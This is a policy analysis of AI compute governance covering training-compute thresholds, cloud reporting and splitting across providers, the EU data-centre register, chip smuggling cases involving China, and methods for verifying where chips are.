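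Lowering the thresholds would deal with some of this, but it would bring in many more harmless projects. A government has to keep raising the threshold to keep a scheme like Egan and Heim's small, but it has to keep lowering the threshold to catch a fixed level of capability as efficiency improves. It therefore has to choose between tracking the few most advanced developers and tracking everyone who reaches a certain capability.

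Supporters of thresholds mostly choose the first. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, but should not by itself decide what safety measures they need. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, while they can test a model's abilities only after some training. A compute threshold also excludes nearly all AI projects immediately. The largest developers benefit from better methods too, and can combine them with more chips to stay ahead of developers who are catching up.

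GPT-5 fits this argument reasonably well. Even if it took less computation than GPT-4.5, it was probably still above the EU's threshold, so the filter would have caught it. The law can also cover some models that the filter misses. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10²⁶ threshold.

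The reply is convincing for the first models to reach a new level of capability. It is much weaker for models that reach the same level a few years later, and it hardly addresses the case of the user with 32 chips. A first filter can flag some harmless cases because officials will examine them again, but nobody will examine a model that never triggered a report.

Chip records should stay useful longer than training thresholds, because running thousands of copies of a model also takes a lot of hardware. Chip records would still miss small users, since 32 H100s have only about 4% of the computing power that triggers the American licence requirement. For those users, a government would need other tools, such as safety tests before release and security for the model.

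## Do the reports catch everything, and can they be checked?

A user with 32 chips falls below any threshold, but a very large customer can also go unreported if it divides its work between providers. Suppose a rule makes each provider report customers who use at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and one company rents from three clouds over the same 90 days:

| Provider | Customer's use (FLOP) | H100s needed at 40% utilisation | Report due? |
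|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10²⁵ | 13,000 | No |
| B | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 11,400 | No |
| C | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,100 | No |
| Total | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | Nobody sees this figure |

All three providers have obeyed the rule. The company may not be hiding anything either, since large developers commonly rent from several clouds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

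Splitting the main training run between cloud companies is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connections between companies' data centres are much slower than those inside one building. Other stages are easier to divide. For example, a developer can use one company's cloud to generate practice material while using another's to update the model.

### Adding up one customer's use

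To find the total, officials need every provider to use the same code for the same customer. They could use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that firms already use in derivatives reports. As with chip purchases, officials would also have to link subsidiaries to their parent companies.

Providers would also have to report customers well below the threshold that the government cares about. The lower this reporting floor, the more providers a customer needs if it wants to reach 10²⁶ FLOP without appearing in any report:

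| Providers report customers who reach | Providers needed to stay out of the reports | H100s at each, over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 16,250 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 | 10,800 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 | 6,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 | 2,950 |

A reporting floor of 10²⁵ would make it quite awkward to hide large compute use by splitting it among providers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a customer that needed 11 providers to stay under the floor would have to use several smaller ones. Each contract would bring another identity check. A lower floor would catch more splitting, but the government would also receive data on many more ordinary customers.

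Providers should send the chip model and chip-hours so that the government can convert them all to FLOP in the same way. If provider A assumed 30% utilisation while the others assumed 40%, its figure would fall to 3 × 10²⁵ and the total to 9 × 10²⁵, and officials would miss the customer because the providers had used different methods.

Resellers need the same reporting duty. If provider C rents its chips from a larger cloud and files no report of its own, the larger cloud will report those chip-hours under C's code, and officials will see only 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the actual customer.

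Even a correct total gives only an upper limit on the size of any single training run, and for the largest developers that limit is too high to be of much use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that many H100s would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 hours. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the estimate, would need less than five days. All five would therefore exceed the threshold every week, whether or not they were training a new model.

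Adding up each customer's compute use centrally is therefore mostly useful for finding a company unknown to regulators that has quietly rented 30,000 chips. An index of customer codes and monthly chip-hours would be enough for this, so the contracts could stay with the providers instead of going into a full registry. Regulators need reports on individual training runs for the developers they already know about.

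### Firms that report on themselves

A provider's report is an independent check on a developer only if they are separate companies. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 suggest that this is true of about half the computing power that the leading developers use:

| Developer | Computing power in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
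| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and together they have about 48% of the total. That share could be as low as 30% or as high as 64% if every estimate were at the end of its range that moves the share furthest in that direction. Some of the computing power in the other three rows is also rented, since Meta has signed deals to rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

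The split between self-owned and rented compute may change soon. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026, which would move some of Anthropic's use into the self-owned half. Meanwhile, SpaceX has started renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Google is the hardest of these companies to check from outside, because it designs its own AI chips, owns the data centres and develops the models. The firms that make and package the chips, and the electricity supplier, hold the main outside records. Because Google's parent company, Alphabet, is on the American list of vetted designers, the chip factory doesn't have to include Google's orders in its quarterly report.

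When a developer buys chips from Nvidia, as SpaceXAI does, the invoices provide an independent figure for its computing capacity. But that figure would not expose an unreported run at a company that can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in five days, because the run could fit into a small part of the company's normal activity.

Reports on the rented half are not fully independent, because the cloud providers have financial ties to the AI companies that rent from them. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues note that competition authorities in the United States and Britain have scrutinized relationships of this kind. The companies also share revenue. The documentation for Epoch AI's estimates cites a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales, about 8% of its revenue.

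Some of the hardware is also installed mainly for one customer. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips at a campus in Indiana by the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. A provider that depends on one customer in this way could lose a lot if its report led a regulator to delay that customer's next model. That is a reason to check such reports more carefully, though it isn't evidence that anyone has falsified one.

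Even companies that report honestly could leave some computing use unreported. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power involved is up to roughly 25% of OpenAI's own. Each company could regard this use as the other's, and then neither would report it. A rule could prevent this by always requiring the company that operates the hardware to report the use and name the model's developer.

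### What tax returns suggest about honest reporting

Tax agencies have long compared what people report about themselves with what others report about them. According to the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), Americans misreported 1% of their wages but 55% of their income from unincorporated businesses outside farming. Employers report wages to the IRS and deduct tax before paying workers, while third parties report little or none of this business income.

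Reporting by others probably doesn't explain all of this huge difference. Self-employed people also have more complicated accounts and more cash income, so they have more chances to make mistakes and to cheat. People who want to hide income may also prefer to work for themselves. Withholding tax also has an effect, since the IRS finds that compliance is higher with third-party reports and higher still when someone also withholds the tax. Compute reporting would have third-party reports but no equivalent of withholding.

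A cloud provider is somewhat like an employer, since it reports on someone it deals with regularly. But an employer has a reason to report wages in full, because it can deduct them from its taxable profit, while the worker would benefit from a lower figure. The tax agency can therefore use one report to check the other. A provider gains nothing from reporting a high FLOP figure and might lose a customer over it, so both sides of a compute contract may prefer a low number.

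Wage reporting also lets a central agency add up amounts from separate reports, which compute reporting does not. If someone has three jobs, the IRS can total the wages because all three employers report them under the same Social Security number.

If officials could compare a provider's report with its bills, a provider that filed a false report would have to falsify the bills too, and its customers and auditors also see those. A developer that owns its cluster has no such bills, so it is closer to the self-employed person in the tax figures.

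The tax evidence suggests that inspectors should start with computing power that its owner uses. It doesn't show that such developers will misreport 55% of their training, because they are few and well known, and understating a training run doesn't directly make them money the way understating income does.

### Europe's register of data centres

The EU already has a central database to which data-centre operators report directly, although its purpose is to measure energy use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set it up as the first phase of a common rating scheme. Operators report figures such as total energy use, IT equipment energy use, and water consumption.

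The first reports, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024. They did not have to include the capacity of IT equipment, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive* by EUDCA, an industry association. Operators have had to report this capacity since 2025, but only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, says operators could also leave out their energy and water figures if they had no system for collecting them in 2023.

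These exemptions were understandable, since nobody can go back and measure last year's water use, but they meant that the sites with the poorest records had the least to report. A compute registry that exempted older equipment in the same way would be missing a huge number of chips from the start. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold chips equivalent to more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025.

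Reported data can be hard to interpret when some operators don't report. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* takes its 87% figure from the Commission's first technical report. The figure is a weighted average for the data centres that reported. If those sites used only half of the sector's energy, and the rest got 50% of theirs from renewable sources, the true figure would be about 69%. The average doesn't show how many operators failed to report, so a registry needs an outside list of sites to check its records against. Electricity companies could provide one for large data centres.

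Outsiders can't easily do this comparison. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) explains that the Commission may publish the database's figures only as totals or averages for a country or the whole EU. The Commission and national governments must keep each site's information confidential. This confidentiality protects operators and would suit a compute registry for the same reason, but it leaves officials to find missing or implausible reports.

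The scheme could also become less uniform, because national governments may ask for extra data, cover more operators or set up their own reporting platforms. The European Commission (2026) drafted another regulation for a data-centre label, which could give operators a commercial reason to report on time. AI compute has no obvious equivalent, because customers gain little from knowing that a provider has told the government about them.

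### Chips that disappear between sellers and users

Reports can't track a chip once someone has lied about where it is going. Large numbers of chips have reached China this way, but estimates vary widely.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI reached it by blending two methods:

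- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Epoch AI listed public allegations from indictments and journalists, then adjusted for false claims and for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** It multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, and added chips that buyers had imported without using a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

The two methods agree fairly well, although both rest on rough assumptions. In the first, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. In the second, a seller might handle anywhere from 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

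The allegations on the list add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. One concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a compute provider in Singapore. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports a higher estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thinks more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, using the power rating of the chip alone. Epoch AI's figures for the whole server would give about 0.7 to 1.0 million. SemiAnalysis didn't publish a number of chips, so it is hard to say how far the two estimates disagree.

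Customs data provide some independent support. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two-sided reporting is meant to reveal such mismatches. However, countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, such as one listing a product's country of origin and the other the last port it left. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to look, but they can't tell from it which shipments were illegal.

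The cases that courts have settled are much smaller than the estimates. According to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The main cases were at different stages in November 2026:

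| Case | Legal position | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Company and owner pleaded guilty | At least $160 million, including attempts |
| Super Micro servers | One contractor pleaded guilty; company's co-founder pleaded not guilty | About $2.5 billion, alleged |
| Earthmade Computer | Owner charged | More than $300 million, alleged |
| Megaspeed | Criminal investigation; company denies smuggling | Disputed |

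The Commerce and Justice departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

The Earthmade case shows that an export record may not reveal where hardware ends up. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million. A packing list showed that they went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to the indictment, an alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. If this is true, a report to BIS based on the packing list would have missed the servers' final destination, even though it named the first one correctly.

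Prosecutors also accuse the firm's owner of giving manufacturers false documents about the final users. A central registry that copied those documents would have stored the same false information. A registry that also required the Malaysian recipient to confirm delivery might have helped, but an accomplice could have given that confirmation.

Renting leaves a different gap in the reports, because a Chinese company can use chips abroad without smuggling any. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China owns or can remotely use about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A second estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need, was nearly the same. Even so, ChinaTalk considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten, mainly because so little is known about smuggling and remote use. It calls for cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

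### What the Megaspeed dispute shows about inspections

Megaspeed has rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal, but American officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025.

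By the registry balance, that left 50,000 chips, or 37%, unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed says inspections by Nvidia and by the American and Malaysian authorities found no evidence of violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. But Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, and Grunewald also cites a report that two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers.

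Nobody outside the investigation can settle this from the published figures, but the dispute shows some of what a registry would need. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*. A registry or an index could have saved that step. Since then the argument has been over where the chips are, which is harder to establish than the sales figure. A list of chip identifiers with the date and place of each inspection would have made that argument much easier to resolve.

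Nvidia was also a poor choice as the only auditor, since it had sold billions of dollars of hardware to the company it was checking. A seller knows how to identify its own chips, so it makes sense for it to help, but a government inspector or independent auditor should choose the sites and keep the results.

### Checking where the chips are

An official can check a chip's location without a visit by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sends the number, the signal can have travelled at most about 800 km there and back, so the chip is within about 400 km of the server.

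Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and no software can make the signal travel faster. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has copied its secret key to another device.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind, and the Chip Security Act, still a bill, could make some form of location check compulsory. The method has limits. A chip stored in a warehouse can't respond, so a missing response doesn't prove smuggling. The circle of possible locations may also cross a border, which matters more for a data centre in northern Vietnam, near China, than for one in Singapore. Even a chip in the right place may be used by an unreported customer.

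### Checking electricity use

Electricity records are available now, because suppliers meter large sites to bill them, and they are useful for exposing implausible claims. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok company in the Super Micro case allegedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. An official who compared the orders with the buyer's electricity connection could have questioned them before the servers left the factory.

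Power is a much weaker guide to the exact amount of computing. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide because the power figure may or may not include cooling, and newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending was nearly the same for 2025 but about 30% higher for 2024.

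Small diversions do not show up in these records. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1,450 watts by Epoch AI's figures, so 758 of the chips, enough to exceed the American licence threshold, use about 1.1 megawatts. Changes in customers' activity would probably alter a 100-megawatt data centre's power use by much more than that.

### Checking on site

Inspectors need no new technology to confirm that the chips are there on the day of the visit. American officials already carry out such checks abroad, including one at Megaspeed in June 2025 with the Singaporean authorities. But inspectors need the host country's agreement, and an owner who knows they are coming can prepare.

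A Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy and related counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment alleges that he helped to set up "dummy" servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. Inspectors should therefore check the identity of a random sample of chips electronically, rather than rely on labels or a count of boxes.

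The checks confirm quite different things:

| Check | What it can confirm | Readiness in late 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies from chips | A working chip is within a certain distance of a server | Optional software; no general legal duty | Chips that are switched off; who is using them |
| Electricity records | A site is large enough and busy enough for the chips it claims | Available for billing | Small diversions; the type of work |
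| Site inspection | Particular chips are present on one day | In use, with the host country's agreement | What happens before and after the visit |

These checks work better together. Suppose an owner registers 10,000 H100s and secretly sells 2,000. The IT load at the site falls from about 14.5 to 11.6 megawatts, which might only mean that some chips are idle. If 2,000 chips also stop responding to location checks, officials have a good reason to visit. If an inspector then asks to see 11 registered chips chosen at random, there is a 91% chance that at least one is missing.

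If the same owner keeps all 10,000 chips but rents 2,000 to a customer it doesn't report, physical checks won't reveal the omission. Location checks on the chips come back correct, the power use looks normal, and the inspector finds every machine. Officials would have to find the customer in the owner's billing records, or in a report from the customer that named the owner.
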